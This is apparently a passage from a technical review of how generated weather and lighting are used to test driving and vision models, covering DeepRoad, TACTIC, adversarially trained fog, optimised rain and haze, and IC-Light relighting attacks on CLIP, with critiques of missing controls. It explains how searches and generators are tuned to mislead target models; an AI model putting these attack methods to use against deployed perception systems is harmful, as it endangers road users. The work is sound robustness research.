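The published version of *DeepRoad* adds a filter that rejects pictures too unlike the training footage. It summarises each picture's content and texture with an image-recognition network, reduces the summary to three numbers, and measures the distance to the nearest training pictures. At one threshold, it rejected all of the real rainy frames, 85% of the snowy ones and 21% of the sunny ones. The sunny frames came from the same source as the training footage, while the others came from YouTube, so the filter may be detecting a different camera as much as different weather. Zhang and colleagues tested the filter only on real pictures. Running it on UNIT's output as well would have shown whether the generated snow resembles real snow by the same measure.

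### Using disagreement to predict a crash

A steering angle that changes when the camera picture is edited is not necessarily dangerous. *A Digital Twin Framework for Metamorphic Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (Zhang, Kantarci and Siddique, 2025) compares large changes in angle with crashes that had already happened in Udacity's driving simulator. It tests DAVE-2, a small steering network from Nvidia. Stable Diffusion XL, a latent diffusion model, lightly edits each picture, and the framework treats a large change in DAVE-2's output as a warning of a crash.

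Of the three edits tested, the one that adds snow did best. The rule based on it gave a warning before 141 of 196 crashes (72%) and raised a false alarm in 15% of the safe cases. In the same comparison, *DeepRoad* caught 22% of the crashes, with false alarms in 6% of the safe cases. The paper reports a precision (the share of warnings followed by a crash) of 66% for the snow rule and 15% for *DeepRoad*.

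Those two precision figures aren't comparable, because the snow rule was tested on 480 safe cases and *DeepRoad* on 3,901. More safe cases mean more chances for a false alarm. If the snow rule kept its 15% false-alarm rate over 3,901 safe cases, it would raise 585 false alarms and its precision would fall to 19%. With the same number of safe cases, one of the older baselines, an autoencoder that flags unfamiliar pictures, would reach about 30% precision, though it catches only 55% of the crashes. The snow rule catches more crashes, but largely in exchange for more false alarms.

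The snow itself also made little difference. Adding snow caught 141 crashes with 72 false alarms, while an edit that only altered the background slightly caught 137 with 77 false alarms. DAVE-2 seems to become unstable shortly before it crashes, and almost any slight change to the image reveals this instability.

### Letting the model drive

In every test so far, the car in the footage follows its original driver's path, whatever steering angle the model returns. In a closed-loop test, the model's steering angle moves the car, and the next picture shows the road from the new position, so small errors can add up. A car with 2.7 metres between its axles, travelling at 54 kilometres an hour with its front wheels 1° off, will be a metre and a half out of position after about 22 metres, or 1.4 seconds, unless the model corrects the drift. A test on recorded frames would show only a constant error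 of 1°, well inside any tolerance in *DeepRoad*'s table. It also can't show whether the model would recover, because the recording contains no pictures from a car that has drifted.

Haq and colleagues measured how often single-frame and closed-loop tests disagree. They ran the driving models Autumn and Chauffeur through 50 random simulator scenarios, including rain, snow and fog. A model passed the single-frame test if its average steering error was under 2.5°, and the closed-loop test if the car stayed within about a metre of the lane's centre.

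| Result | Autumn | Chauffeur |
|---|---|---|
| Passed both tests | 4 | 9 |
| Passed on single frames, failed in closed loop | 22 | 17 |
| Failed on single frames, passed in closed loop | 0 | 0 |
| Failed both tests | 24 | 24 |

The single-frame test missed almost half of Autumn's closed-loop failures. In one scenario, the error stayed below 1° in every frame while the car strayed more than 1.5 metres. The share missed depends on the chosen limits, and both models had learned from real video and drove badly in this simulator. Still, whenever the two tests disagreed, the model had passed the single-frame test and failed the closed-loop one. *Mind the Gap!* (Stocco, Pulfer and Tonella, 2021) likewise concludes that average prediction error is a poor guide to how a model drives.

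A diffusion model is hard to run inside a driving simulator because it takes about a second per picture and may draw consecutive frames differently. *Efficient Domain Augmentation for Autonomous Driving Testing Using Diffusion Models* (Baresi, Hu and colleagues, 2024) solves both problems by training a CycleGAN to imitate examples produced by diffusion models. The CycleGAN takes 12 milliseconds per picture and lengthens a simulator run by 2%. The simulator still handles the physics, so a collision in the test results from the path the car took in the simulation.

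The study compared three ways of making the examples. Instruction editing redraws the whole picture from a written request. Inpainting keeps the road's pixels and repaints everything else. The third method starts with inpainting, then lightly redraws the result while following the edges of the original picture. An automatic check then outlines the road in the original and edited pictures, and rejects the edited one if the outlines match too poorly.

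Four steering models each drove under nine conditions, with each condition made in all three ways, for a total of 108 runs. The models left the lane or hit something 600 times, and these failures break down as follows.

| Method | Sunny, summer, afternoon | Autumn, desert, winter | Dust storm, forest, night | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction editing | 35 | 124 | 252 | 411 |
| Inpainting | 12 | 24 | 61 | 97 |
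| Inpainting with refinement | 22 | 20 | 50 | 92 |

Baresi and colleagues claim to have found 20 times as many failures as the simulator's own weather and lighting settings, which produced 31. But more than two-thirds of the 600 failures they found came from instruction editing. People rated its pictures the least realistic, and the automatic check rejected 48% of its output. The researchers accept that the lack of realism may itself mislead the models.

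The left-hand column comes close to providing the control that *DeepRoad* lacked. Sunny, summer and afternoon scenes resemble the models' training data, yet 36 runs on such scenes produced 69 failures. Baresi and colleagues interpret these as faults that the simulator's own scenes had not exposed. Since the weather can hardly have caused them, I expect many are due to the generator's drawing style, which is also present in the dust storm and night scenes.

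They also tested InterFuser, a more capable system with three cameras and a laser scanner, in the CARLA city simulator. It ran no red lights and hit no vehicles in the original scenes, but ran 25 red lights and had three collisions under the generated conditions. There were nine generated conditions and only one original, so InterFuser probably had more opportunities to fail under the generated ones. The automatic check compares the outlines of traffic lights, so it would not detect whether the CycleGAN had dulled a red lamp to grey.

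### When a good driver would act differently

None of those nine conditions is rain, snow or fog. Baresi and colleagues left out rain and snow because a slippery road might call for a different steering angle. They did keep "winter", which an image generator may well draw with snow. *DeepRoad*, by contrast, assumes the angle stays about the same.

*DeepRoad*'s assumption holds up fairly well for steering on an ordinary bend. Yang and Bos (2026) point out in *Tracking the Invisible* that drivers in snow follow the wheel tracks of earlier cars, which give better grip and can shift the centre of the lane. But a shifted path around the same bend has nearly the same curve. On a bend with a radius of 100 metres, the car in the earlier example needs its front wheels at about 1.5°, and moving its path sideways by a metre changes that angle by about 1%, which is well within a 10° tolerance. A driver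 who crosses between tracks, steers round a drift or catches a skid may need a much larger change, and the relation can then count good driving as an error.

Unlike the steering angle, a car's speed should change in snow, because a good driver slows down. Braking from 90 kilometres an hour takes about 45 metres on dry asphalt and 160 on packed snow, assuming typical friction values of 0.7 and 0.2. *DeepRoad* tests only steering, so a model that held the right angle at full speed through a snowstorm would pass.

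Newer metamorphic relations allow the correct driving response to change with the weather. *Constrained Co-evolutionary Metamorphic Differential Testing for Autonomous Systems with an Interpretability Approach* (2025) includes a rule that the car's speed should fall when the weather changes from sunny to rainy. In *AutoMT*, Liang, Tan and colleagues (2025) use language models to derive such rules from German and Californian traffic law, with possible responses including "slow down" and "keep current". They edit one picture with a diffusion model and generate the following frames with a video model, which reduces flicker. The rules that require slowing don't specify by how much, so a car that slows from 90 to 89 satisfies them. Each *AutoMT* test lasts only a second.

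Lane markings are the more serious problem for the steering relation. Real snow often hides them, so *SnowyLane* (2025) locates the lane from roadside posts instead. If generated snow covers the lines as real snow would, a model that steers wrongly has a real weakness, even though the picture no longer contains the cue it relied on. If the generator erases a line that real rain would have left visible, the failure is not evidence that the model would fail in real rain. If the generator moves a line, the model may be right to change its steering angle to follow it.

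*DeepRoad*'s counts mix all of these cases. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the network can drop objects such as trees or cars, and they had no automatic check for this. Baresi and colleagues' outline check would catch a road that bends the wrong way, but it treats the road as one solid shape, so a line could vanish from the middle without affecting the score. Inpainting avoids this problem by leaving the road untouched in its examples, but the images are less physically plausible because no camera could record a dust storm that stops at the edge of the road.

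A tester could separate the cases by locating the lane lines before and after translation and discarding frames in which they moved. If the lines have disappeared, people could mark where they would drive using only the translated picture. If their paths match the original road, the picture still holds enough information to steer by, and the model's failure to use it can fairly be counted against it.

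## Searching for the weather that misleads a driving model most

*DeepRoad* applied the same snow to every steering model it tested. A search instead tailors the weather to the target model. The more the search can change, the more likely it is to exploit faults in the program that renders the weather.

The most constrained searches adjust the terms of a formula for rain or haze. Researchers have tried these on image classifiers and object detectors, but not on steering models. Li and colleagues searched the style codes of an already trained image-translation network for weather that disrupts steering. Machiraju and Balasubramanian instead trained the translation network itself to disrupt steering.

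### Rain and haze from a formula

In *Adversarial Rain Attack and Defensive Deraining for DNN Perception*, Zhai, Juefei-Xu and colleagues (2020) simulated rain with scattered bright points. Their program slides the points across the picture in small steps and adds up the copies to imitate drops falling while a camera's shutter is open. It then adds the streaks to the photograph. The search can change the brightness of the points, the direction and length of the slide, and the weight of each copy. It takes 20 steps guided by the target model's gradients and keeps the picture that gives the highest error.

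Limits on all of these settings are meant to keep the rain looking natural. The points may fill only a small share of the pixels, usually 0.5%, or about 450 streaks in a picture 299 pixels square. But each streak has its own brightness weights, so the search probably has well over a thousand numbers to adjust. The limits don't require neighbouring streaks to match, although real drops in one shower look much alike.

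Zhai and colleagues tested what the search added by comparing optimised rain with ordinary rain covering the same area of the picture. They optimised the rain against one classifier, Inception v3, then showed the same pictures to three others. The table gives the percentage of pictures on which the attack succeeded.

| Rain | Inception v3 (target) | Inception v4 | Inception-ResNet v2 | Xception |
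|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, light | 39.3 | 38.5 | 36.4 | 38.8 |
| Optimised, light | 81.5 | 46.7 | 41.8 | 53.0 |
| Ordinary, heavier | 45.5 | 43.2 | 41.6 | 44.0 |
| Optimised, heavier | 98.6 | 54.3 | 50.1 | 62.5 |

Optimising the light rain adds 42 percentage points against Inception v3 but only 5 to 14 against the other three classifiers, so between an eighth and a third of the gain transfers. About two-thirds of the corresponding gain transferred when Zhang and colleagues relit faces at their larger limit. Most of the gain from optimising the rain therefore seems specific to Inception v3, as one would expect when the search can adjust hundreds of streaks separately.

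As a baseline, Zhai and colleagues used ordinary rain from an existing method and matched only the area of the streaks, so the two kinds of rain may also differ in brightness or texture. Running their own program with random settings would have removed any such difference.

They also attacked Faster R-CNN, an object detector, on KITTI, a collection of street scenes filmed from a car. Its score fell from 74.6 on clear pictures to 5.6 in the optimised rain. The score is mean average precision, out of 100, which rewards finding objects, naming them correctly and drawing accurate boxes around them. Four other versions of Faster R-CNN, which the search had not used, fell from between 72 and 78 to between 12 and 18. This comparison did not include ordinary rain. On the classifiers that the search had not used, ordinary rain had at least 70% of the success rate of optimised rain, so it could also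 account for much of the damage to these detectors.

Weather effects can mislead a vision model even when nobody has optimised them. *fakeWeather* (Marchisio, Caramia and colleagues, 2022) drew a fixed mask of rain, snow or hail over 32-by-32-pixel images, without any search. Three networks then misread between 30% and 82.5% of the images. The 30% figure overstates the mask's effect, because that network already misread about 20% of clear images.

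Zhai and colleagues tried to reproduce their optimised rain with a watering can and an electric fan. They matched the amount and direction of the water, and the detector also failed on the resulting photograph. But they could not reproduce the brightness weights, and they acknowledge that the real and generated rain don't look very similar. They also did not try the same amount of water in another direction, which would have shown whether the optimised settings mattered.

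Haze attacks show more clearly how much extra freedom helps a search. In *AdvHaze*, Gao, Guo and colleagues (2021) attacked four ImageNet classifiers, using a network to estimate distances and the same haze equation that Sakaridis and colleagues applied to city streets. In one version, the search sets two numbers for the whole picture, the density of the haze and the brightness of its glow. In the other, both can vary from pixel to pixel, and a blurring filter keeps neighbouring values similar.

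The attack succeeded on 3% to 9% of the photographs with uniform haze, which is set by two numbers, and on 96% to nearly 100% with smoothly varying haze, depending on the classifier. These are presumably percentages of the photographs that each classifier labeled correctly in clear air, since all four misclassify more than a fifth of ImageNet even without added haze. Even the worst uniform haze that the search could find was almost harmless, so nearly all the damage came from the pattern of the haze.

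The patterns also fooled classifiers that the search had not used. Patterns made for ResNet-50 fooled the other three classifiers 43% to 46% of the time, compared with 2% to 7% for uniform haze made for ResNet-50. The patterns are therefore unlikely to work only because of quirks in one network.

Real haze can be patchy, and a low sun lights it unevenly, so a smooth pattern could occur naturally. But the search fits each pattern to one photograph. From a moving car, the patches would shift against the scene from frame to frame, and a pattern that misled a classifier in one frame might not mislead it in the next. Gao and colleagues don't give the width of the blurring filter, which determines whether a patch of haze covers a whole street or a single door handle.

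When a weather model has only a few settings, a tester can try the whole range instead of searching for the worst point. *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (2026) does this with five object detectors looking for a stop sign in a driving simulator. One of them, YOLOv8, performs consistently worse as fog density rises from zero to 67%. A sweep like this shows where performance starts to drop, unlike an optimiser that reports only the worst setting. It becomes impractical as settings multiply, because ten values for each of eight settings make 100 million combinations.

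### One style for a whole drive

TACTIC, which Li and colleagues presented in 2021, searches the style codes of MUNIT. In Huang and colleagues' version of MUNIT, a style code has eight numbers, drawn during training from a standard normal distribution. By that count, TACTIC has fewer settings than the rain program, but a style can alter anything that MUNIT has learned to associate with the weather, including road texture, sky and lane markings.

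The style acts on the decoder, the part of MUNIT that turns codes back into a picture. The decoder holds many channels, each a map of how strongly some visual feature appears at each place. A small network converts the eight numbers into two values for each channel, g and b, and the decoder replaces every value z in that channel with

g · (z − μ) / σ + b

where μ and σ are the channel's own mean and standard deviation. Suppose a channel responds to pale lines, and that lane markings lie 2 standard deviations above its mean while bare tarmac lies 0.5 below. With g = 1, markings and tarmac differ by 2.5. With g = 0.2, they differ by only 0.5, and the markings may fade from the finished picture. The same g applies everywhere in the channel, so this step can't pick out one marking and leave the others alone.

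Li and colleagues search with a (1+1) evolution strategy, named for its one parent and one offspring. It starts with a random style as the parent and makes a random variation of it. If the variation scores higher, it becomes the new parent, and otherwise the search discards it. The search stops after 100 variations in a row without improvement. Li and colleagues repeat the search until they have four styles, each of which takes about 15 hours to find.

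Much of that time goes into applying every candidate style to all 5,614 frames of Udacity's test drive. TACTIC needs the average result because it searches for a condition that misleads the model throughout the drive. Averaging guards well against the kind of pattern that *AdvHaze* fits to a single photograph, since a pattern that works in one frame barely changes an average over thousands. It does not protect against a fault that a style produces in every frame, such as smeared lane markings.

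The score of a style s is

F(s) = C(s) + D(s) / (D(s) + 1)

D is the average change in steering angle between the original frames and the translated ones. Li and colleagues describe it as the ability to detect more errors, although it doesn't count how many changes exceed a tolerance. C measures neuron coverage, which they use to make the search find different kinds of error rather than repeatedly finding the same one.

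To calculate coverage, they first record each neuron's lowest and highest output on the steering model's training pictures. One version of C divides that range into 1,000 sections and rewards reaching sections that earlier styles have not. The other version, which produced the results below, rewards pushing a neuron's output outside its recorded range.

The relative weight of each part of the score depends on the unit of D, which the formula does not specify. Suppose one style changes the angle by 9° on average and reaches 5% of the remaining regions, while another changes it by 19° and reaches none. In degrees, both score 0.95. In radians, the first scores 0.19 and the second 0.25, so the search would keep the second.

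Rewarding coverage can also lead the search to unrealistic weather. Neurons leave their recorded range when an image is unlike the training footage. For a model trained on sunny roads, real snow at night could cause this, but so could smears and false colours from the generator. In the experiments, optimised night styles reached 36% of the regions outside the recorded ranges, compared with 3% for random night styles. The score rewarded this coverage, so the search chose night images that were much less like the steering model's training footage than those MUNIT usually generates.

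Li and colleagues tested three steering models, Dave-orig, Dave-dropout and Chauffeur, under five conditions, and trained MUNIT on YouTube footage for each condition. The table shows how often Dave-orig's steering angle changed by more than 10° or 30° after translation. Each figure is an average over ten runs, with four styles applied to the whole drive for a total of 22,456 pictures. "Best random" is a search that draws new styles at random and keeps the one that scores highest, using the same score.

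| Condition | Random, over 10° | Best random, over 10° | Evolution, over 10° | Random, over 30° | Best random, over 30° | Evolution, over 30° |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sunshine | 5.8% | 6.5% | 11.7% | <0.1% | <0.1% | 0.1% |
| Rain | 6.6% | 16.2% | 43.6% | <0.1% | <0.1% | 8.6% |
| Night | 13.2% | 70.5% | 83.2% | 0.1% | 1.7% | 38.4% |
| Snow by day | 16.1% | 43.3% | 59.9% | <0.1% | <0.1% | 3.8% |
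| Snow at night | 32.6% | 86.1% | 93.0% | 3.3% | 44.3% | 64.8% |

Li and colleagues report consistent results for the other two models. *DeepRoad*'s single translation into rain changed Dave-orig's angle by more than 10° in 9% of frames, close to the figure for random rain.

The sunshine row is a useful control, although Li and colleagues don't present it as one. Translating Udacity's frames into the style of sunny footage from another source adds no bad weather, but it changes the steering angle by more than 10° in 5.8% of pictures, compared with 6.6% for random rain. Most of the effect of random rain could therefore come from the translation itself, or from differences in camera and location. After the search, the rate rises to 43.6% for rain and only 11.7% for sunshine, so the rain styles contain something much more harmful than a change of camera, though the table can't show whether it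 is the rain.

Some of evolution's gain comes from making many attempts, which "best random" also does. For snow at night, choosing among random styles raises the 10° figure from 33% to 86%, and evolution adds only 7 points more. In rain, evolution adds far more. The two methods may have had different numbers of tries, because the stopping rule lets a search continue while it keeps improving.

The larger errors are harder to interpret. In rain, both random methods almost never produced a change of more than 30°, while evolution did so in 8.6% of pictures. Evolution may have found a rare but legitimate kind of rain, or it may have left the part of the style space where MUNIT learned to generate rain, since repeated variations can move a style far from its starting point and the score doesn't penalize distance.

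A tester could check this by measuring the length of each style code, which is the square root of the sum of its squared numbers. A code of eight numbers drawn from the training distribution usually has a length near 2.8. The length exceeds 5 about once in 640 draws and 6 about once in 57,000. If the code for TACTIC's harmful rain had a length of 3, MUNIT would at least be using the kind of code it was trained on. At a length of 6, the picture would depend on how the network handles codes that almost never occurred in training.

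*Search-based DNN Testing and Retraining with GAN-enhanced Simulations* (Attaoui, Pastore and Briand, 2024) deals with bad pictures during the search. Its method, DESIGNATE, varies the position and direction of a simulated car. The simulator produces a map labelling every pixel as road, car, building and so on, and a translation network turns the map into an image resembling a photograph of a European street. The target model then has to recover the labels from that image. Because the correct labels come from the simulator, DESIGNATE doesn't have to assume, as TACTIC does, that the answer for the original picture is also right for the translated one.

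Attaoui and colleagues warn that a model under test may do badly because the generated picture is outside the model's intended domain or no longer matches the labels. They include a score meant to separate such pictures from useful ones. They report that DESIGNATE finds worse and more varied failures than TACTIC, but DESIGNATE searches over scenes, so the comparison is weak evidence of which method is better at finding harmful weather.

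Generators have improved much since MUNIT. *AutoAWG* (2026) turns ordinary driving video into fog, rain, snow or night, and in its examples vehicles and traffic signs stay in place and the weather stays steady from frame to frame. A search like TACTIC's could avoid some of MUNIT's faults by using such a generator. Searches have also moved to diffusion models. *Systematic Discovery of Semantic Attacks in Online Map Construction through Conditional Diffusion* (2026) uses one to look for harmful conditions close to the latent code of a real scene.

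### A generator trained to mislead

A search through a fixed generator can find only the weather that the generator already knows how to draw. Machiraju and Balasubramanian removed that restriction by making the steering model part of the generator's training. They began with CycleGAN and about 3,700 sunny driving frames, along with a similar number of foggy pictures from Zurich. They then trained the network to minimise

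(1 − α) · L_CycleGAN + α · (θ − |N(G(x)) − N(x)|)

L_CycleGAN is CycleGAN's usual loss, which is low when the fog looks real and a second network can remove it. G is the generator that adds fog to a sunny frame x, and N is the steering model, which stays fixed. The last term falls as the fog moves the predicted angle further from the one predicted for the sunny frame. The weight α balances realistic fog against a large change in angle, and θ is the smallest change that Machiraju and Balasubramanian wanted. They chose α = 0.2 and θ = 0.5 radians, or about 29° of steering-wheel rotation.

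This generator has far more freedom than TACTIC's search because training adjusts all of its weights and the finished network can alter each frame differently. It needs the steering model's gradients only during training. Once trained, it can add harmful fog to a new frame in one pass.

Machiraju and Balasubramanian also trained an ordinary CycleGAN and compared the steering angles for the two kinds of fog on the same scenes. For AutoPilot, the angles differed by an average of 1.09 radians, or 62°, with a standard deviation of 0.9. For a second steering model, from Comma AI, they differed by an average of 0.76 radians, or 44°, with a standard deviation of 0.7. Both pictures came from the same type of generator, so the difference must come from adding the steering term or from chance variation between training runs.

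It doesn't show how much harm ordinary fog does, but another of the paper's results allows a rough estimate. Before any retraining, AutoPilot's deviation under the adversarial fog was 1.81 radians. If that is the average distance from the steering angle in sun on the same frames, and changing ordinary fog to adversarial fog shifts the angle by an average of 1.09 radians, then ordinary fog must shift it by at least 1.81 − 1.09 = 0.72 radians, or 41°. The same calculation gives at least 1.12 radians for the Comma AI model. Ordinary CycleGAN fog would then already be very harmful, either because the models can't handle fog or because they can't handle CycleGAN's images.

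The results depend heavily on the weight α. At 0.5, where both parts of the loss count equally, Machiraju and Balasubramanian describe the image quality as "completely wrecked". At 0.8 the quality was again worse than at 0.2, and the losses kept oscillating. When they also applied a steering term to the network that removes fog, the images became distorted. They suspect that a generator dominated by the steering term might produce blank images, since a blank image can also change the steering angle. The steering term does not reward fog, so any resemblance to fog has to come from the rest of the loss.

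Machiraju and Balasubramanian report badly damaged images at θ = 0, good ones at 0.5, and slower training at 1. The published formula doesn't explain these differences, because θ is a constant in it, and adding a constant to a loss doesn't change which generator minimizes it or how training gets there. The setting would matter if the loss stopped falling once changes exceeded θ, but training can't have used such a cut-off, because the steering term went far below zero at θ = 0. The differences may be chance variation between runs. The lack of a cut-off would also explain why a generator with a target of 0.5 radians went well past it, since the loss would have kept falling as the changes grew.

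### Fog or hidden signal?

The generator could lower the steering term just as far by drawing ordinary fog and adding a faint pixel pattern that makes AutoPilot steer wrongly. That would be a conventional pixel attack on a foggy image, and it would reveal nothing about driving in fog.

CycleGAN is known to hide information in this way. In *CycleGAN, a Master of Steganography*, Chu, Zhmoginov and Sandler (2017) trained it to turn aerial photographs into maps and back. One photograph showed a white roof with a pattern of black dots. The map showed the same area as solid grey, but the reconstructed photograph had every dot in the right place. When the researchers increased the map's contrast, they found fine variation in areas that had looked empty.

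They then tested how fragile the hidden information was. Random noise with a standard deviation of only 3 levels out of 256 changed the reconstructed photograph about as much as any stronger noise could. Saving the map as a JPEG, which discards fine detail, destroyed the reconstruction. Smoother noise, in which neighbouring pixels change together, had little effect. Most of the hidden information must therefore have been in faint, pixel-scale detail.

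The cause is CycleGAN's requirement that the second network recover the original picture. A map doesn't show the colour of a roof, so the first network can meet the requirement only by storing the colour where neither a viewer nor the discriminator will notice it. Chu and colleagues point out that this amounts to training one network to make adversarial examples for the other, which becomes more sensitive to them as it trains.

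Fog creates the same pressure. Dense fog should hide a distant building completely, but the network that removes the fog has to restore it. Training therefore pushes the generator that adds fog to hide fine detail in it, even without a steering term. Adding the term creates a second pressure to hide detail, because training then also uses exact information about which pixel changes move the steering angle. The discriminator penalises changes that make the fog look false, which favours changes too faint for it to detect.

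It is unknown whether Machiraju and Balasubramanian's generator did this, but their measurements show that it also made large changes. The mean squared difference between ordinary and adversarial fog for AutoPilot is about 803, so a typical colour value differs by 28 levels, far more than the 3 levels of noise that were enough to erase Chu and colleagues' hidden signal. The adversarial fog is no further from the sunny picture than ordinary fog is, with a mean squared difference of 3,024 compared with 3,172. The steering term therefore seems to have rearranged the change rather than simply made the fog thicker, but an average over all pixels can't show whether it did so in broad patches or in fine detail.

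Several controls could separate the two explanations. Each starts from two pictures of the same scene, one with ordinary CycleGAN fog and the other with adversarial fog, and measures how far the steering angle is from its value in ordinary fog.

| Test | If visible fog causes the change | If a faint, fine pattern causes it |
|---|---|---|
| Save the adversarial picture as a JPEG, or add slight noise | Change remains | Change mostly disappears |
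| Add only the smooth part of the difference to ordinary fog | Large change | Small change |
| Add only the fine detail of the difference to ordinary fog | Small change | Large change |
| Show the adversarial picture to another steering model | Change probably remains | Change probably shrinks |

The JPEG test needs a control because a steering model may respond to compression itself. A tester should compress the ordinary fog picture in the same way and compare the model's responses to the two compressed pictures. Blurring the difference between the pictures gives its smooth part, and subtracting that from the original difference gives the fine part.

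Machiraju and Balasubramanian report none of these tests. The test with another steering model would have been particularly easy, because they had already trained one fog generator against AutoPilot and another against the Comma AI model. They needed only to run each model on the fog made to mislead the other. In the rain experiments by Zhai and colleagues, this kind of test showed that most of the search's gain was specific to its target.

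Passing all four tests would rule out a faint pixel signal as the main cause, but it wouldn't prove that the fog was natural. The patterns in *AdvHaze* are smooth, transfer to other networks fairly often, and might well survive compression, although each was optimized for a single photograph. One could test whether the fog is natural by estimating distances in the scene and using the standard fog equation to find the uniform fog that best matches the adversarial picture. If the steering model also fails in the uniform fog, the fog's density is enough to explain the failure. If it steers normally, the failure depends on something the generator added that uniform fog lacks.

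## Relighting photographs to mislead vision-language models

Machiraju and Balasubramanian's fog generator could have hidden a signal in its fog because it was trained to mislead the steering model. An attacker can reduce that risk by using an existing relighting model built for photographers and designers, keeping its weights fixed, and searching only over the light it receives. Two 2025 studies attack vision-language models this way, both using IC-Light. Their results are evidence about the effects of lighting only to the extent that IC-Light renders light correctly.

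### What IC-Light learns about light

IC-Light is a latent diffusion model that redraws a photograph under new light. The user can describe the light in words or supply a background picture whose lighting the subject should match. *Scaling In-the-Wild Training for Diffusion-Based Illumination Harmonization and Editing* (Zhang, Rao and Agrawala, 2025) describes how the model was trained on more than 10 million examples. Each example contains two pictures of one subject in different light and a small map of the light in the second picture. The network learns to produce the second picture from the first picture and the map.

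Real pairs of this kind are scarce. About 4 million of the examples are computer renderings of 3D objects, and a smaller set comes from light stages, rigs that photograph a person or object under one lamp at a time. The other 6 million start from ordinary pictures. A program estimates the surface colours in each picture, then adds artificial shading, shadows and highlights to make the "before" version. The original picture is the "after". Zhang, Rao and Agrawala chose these 6 million from 50 million by keeping those that matched phrases such as "beautiful lighting". IC-Light was therefore probably trained on too many pictures with flattering light and too few with the dim or harsh light that a tester would care about.

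Training on such data alone tends to produce a model that changes the subject along with the light. To discourage this, the researchers used the same rule as *3DPR*, that light from separate lamps adds up. If I is the picture under a given light, then for lamps A and B

I(A + B) = I(A) + I(B)

During training, they randomly split each light map into two parts, had the network make a prediction for each, and penalised it if the two predictions didn't combine into the right result for the whole map. When they removed this penalty, colours drifted, and in some pictures the difference between red and blue areas vanished.

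The penalty guarantees less than the rule it is based on. The rule holds for raw brightness, but IC-Light works in the latent space of ordinary photographs, where values don't add up in this way. Zhang, Rao and Agrawala therefore replaced the plain sum with a small network that learns how to combine the two predictions, and this network can adapt to errors the penalty is meant to expose. The penalty also has only a tenth of the weight of the main loss, covers the subject but not the background, and applies only during training.

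A model could satisfy the rule exactly and still be wrong. Suppose a patch on a cup should have a brightness of 40 under lamp A, 60 under lamp B and 100 under both. A model that draws 20, 30 and 50 passes the test, but its cup is half as bright as it should be. Only the main loss discourages this error, and it can't rule it out. *SyncLight* (2026) explains that captured images alone don't determine shape, material and lighting uniquely. A white cup in dim light and a grey cup in bright light can look identical, so any relighter has to rely on assumptions about the scene.

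Zhang, Rao and Agrawala measured the remaining error on 50,000 renderings not used to train IC-Light. They found a peak signal-to-noise ratio of 23.7 decibels, which corresponds to a typical error of about 17 levels on the 0-to-255 scale. Without the penalty, the error was about 25 levels. IC-Light's ordinary errors are therefore about as large as the 16-level limit on a typical pixel attack. They aren't aimed at any target model, but a search over thousands of lights can find pictures in which they happen to mislead it.

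### Three lamps and a search

*When Lighting Deceives* (Liu, Ruan et al., 2025) introduces the Illumination Transformation Attack (ITA), which directly targets four versions of CLIP. CLIP has one encoder for images and another for text, trained so that a picture and its caption produce similar lists of numbers. To classify a photograph, CLIP compares the photograph's list with the lists for labels such as "dog" and "bus", and picks the closest. ITA looks for lighting that lowers the probability CLIP gives the right label.

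ITA describes the light as a few soft spots on the picture. The brightness at a point p is

F(p) = Σ Iᵢ · exp( −|p − cᵢ|² / 2rᵢ² )

Each lamp i has a centre at position c, a strength I (from 0.5 to 1) and a radius r (from 10 to 50 pixels). Its light falls to 61% of peak strength at a distance of r from the centre, and to about 1% at 3r. The main experiments use three lamps, so the search adjusts 12 numbers. IC-Light then redraws the photograph using the resulting light pattern as a guide.

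The search method is CMA-ES (covariance matrix adaptation evolution strategy). In each round, it draws 20 sets of lamp settings from a bell-shaped distribution, and IC-Light relights the photograph with each one. CMA-ES then moves the centre of the distribution towards the settings that scored best and stretches it in the directions where good settings lie. Over 200 rounds, this produces up to 4,000 relit versions of one photograph. The supplement to *When Lighting Deceives* (2025) reports that the search takes about 40 minutes of GPU time per photograph.

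Liu and colleagues chose CMA-ES, which needs no gradients, because they consider IC-Light non-differentiable. LightD, the other 2025 attack, computes gradients through IC-Light, so the obstacle to using gradients is more likely to be memory and time.

Two penalties are meant to restrain the search. The first, LPIPS, compares the features that an image-recognition network extracts from the original and relit pictures, and grows as those features diverge. The second grows when two lamps have nearly the same settings, because all three might otherwise merge into one. As printed, the objective adds both penalties to a loss that the search maximises. This would reward distorted pictures and clustered lamps, so the program presumably subtracts the penalties instead.

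Liu and colleagues tested ITA on 300 photographs from COCO, a collection of everyday scenes, with ten from each of 30 categories. The models chose among 80 labels. The table gives the percentage of photographs that each model labelled correctly.

| Model | Original | Random lamps | Optimised lamps |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCLIP ViT-B/16 | 97 | 71 | 46 |
| Meta-CLIP ViT-L/14 | 98 | 81 | 64 |
| EVA-CLIP ViT-G/14 | 98 | 93 | 84 |
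| OpenAI CLIP ViT-L/14 | 93 | 67 | 51 |

Random lamps account for about half of the total loss in accuracy for OpenCLIP and Meta-CLIP, 36% for EVA-CLIP and 62% for OpenAI CLIP. An older attack that searches for the most damaging shadow left accuracy between 79% and 95%, and random lamps lowered it further for every model. Much of ITA's effect therefore comes from relighting the whole picture with IC-Light, regardless of the lamps chosen.

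The random baseline also seems to use one draw per photograph, while the search can try 4,000. If random lamps had the same 29% chance of causing an OpenCLIP error on every photograph, two independent draws would cause at least one error on 50% of the photographs, and three draws on 64%. The search caused errors on 54%. Under the same assumption for EVA-CLIP, with a 7% chance per draw, 20 draws would cause errors on 77% of the photographs, but the search caused errors on 16%.

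Most likely, the chance of failure varies widely between photographs, with some failing under many lights and most under almost none. The penalty for visual change may also have limited the search. Liu and colleagues also draw the final lamps from the finished distribution instead of keeping the most misleading picture found, which could lose some failures. ITA has no best-of-random baseline like TACTIC's, so it is unclear how much CMA-ES itself contributes.

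### Light, or the drawing of light?

None of these figures separates the effect of the new lighting from the effect of other changes IC-Light makes to the image. Zhang, Rao and Agrawala warn that diffusion models tend to introduce random changes and have trouble keeping fine detail. A relit photograph of a sheep can therefore lose the texture of the wool even if the new light is gentle. As with *DeepRoad*, the experiments lack a control in which the generator redraws each picture under its original conditions.

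A second control would keep the lamps the same but vary the random noise from which IC-Light's diffusion process starts. If a lamp arrangement misleads CLIP under one noise pattern but not under nine others, the failure depends on the noise, which has no counterpart in a real room.

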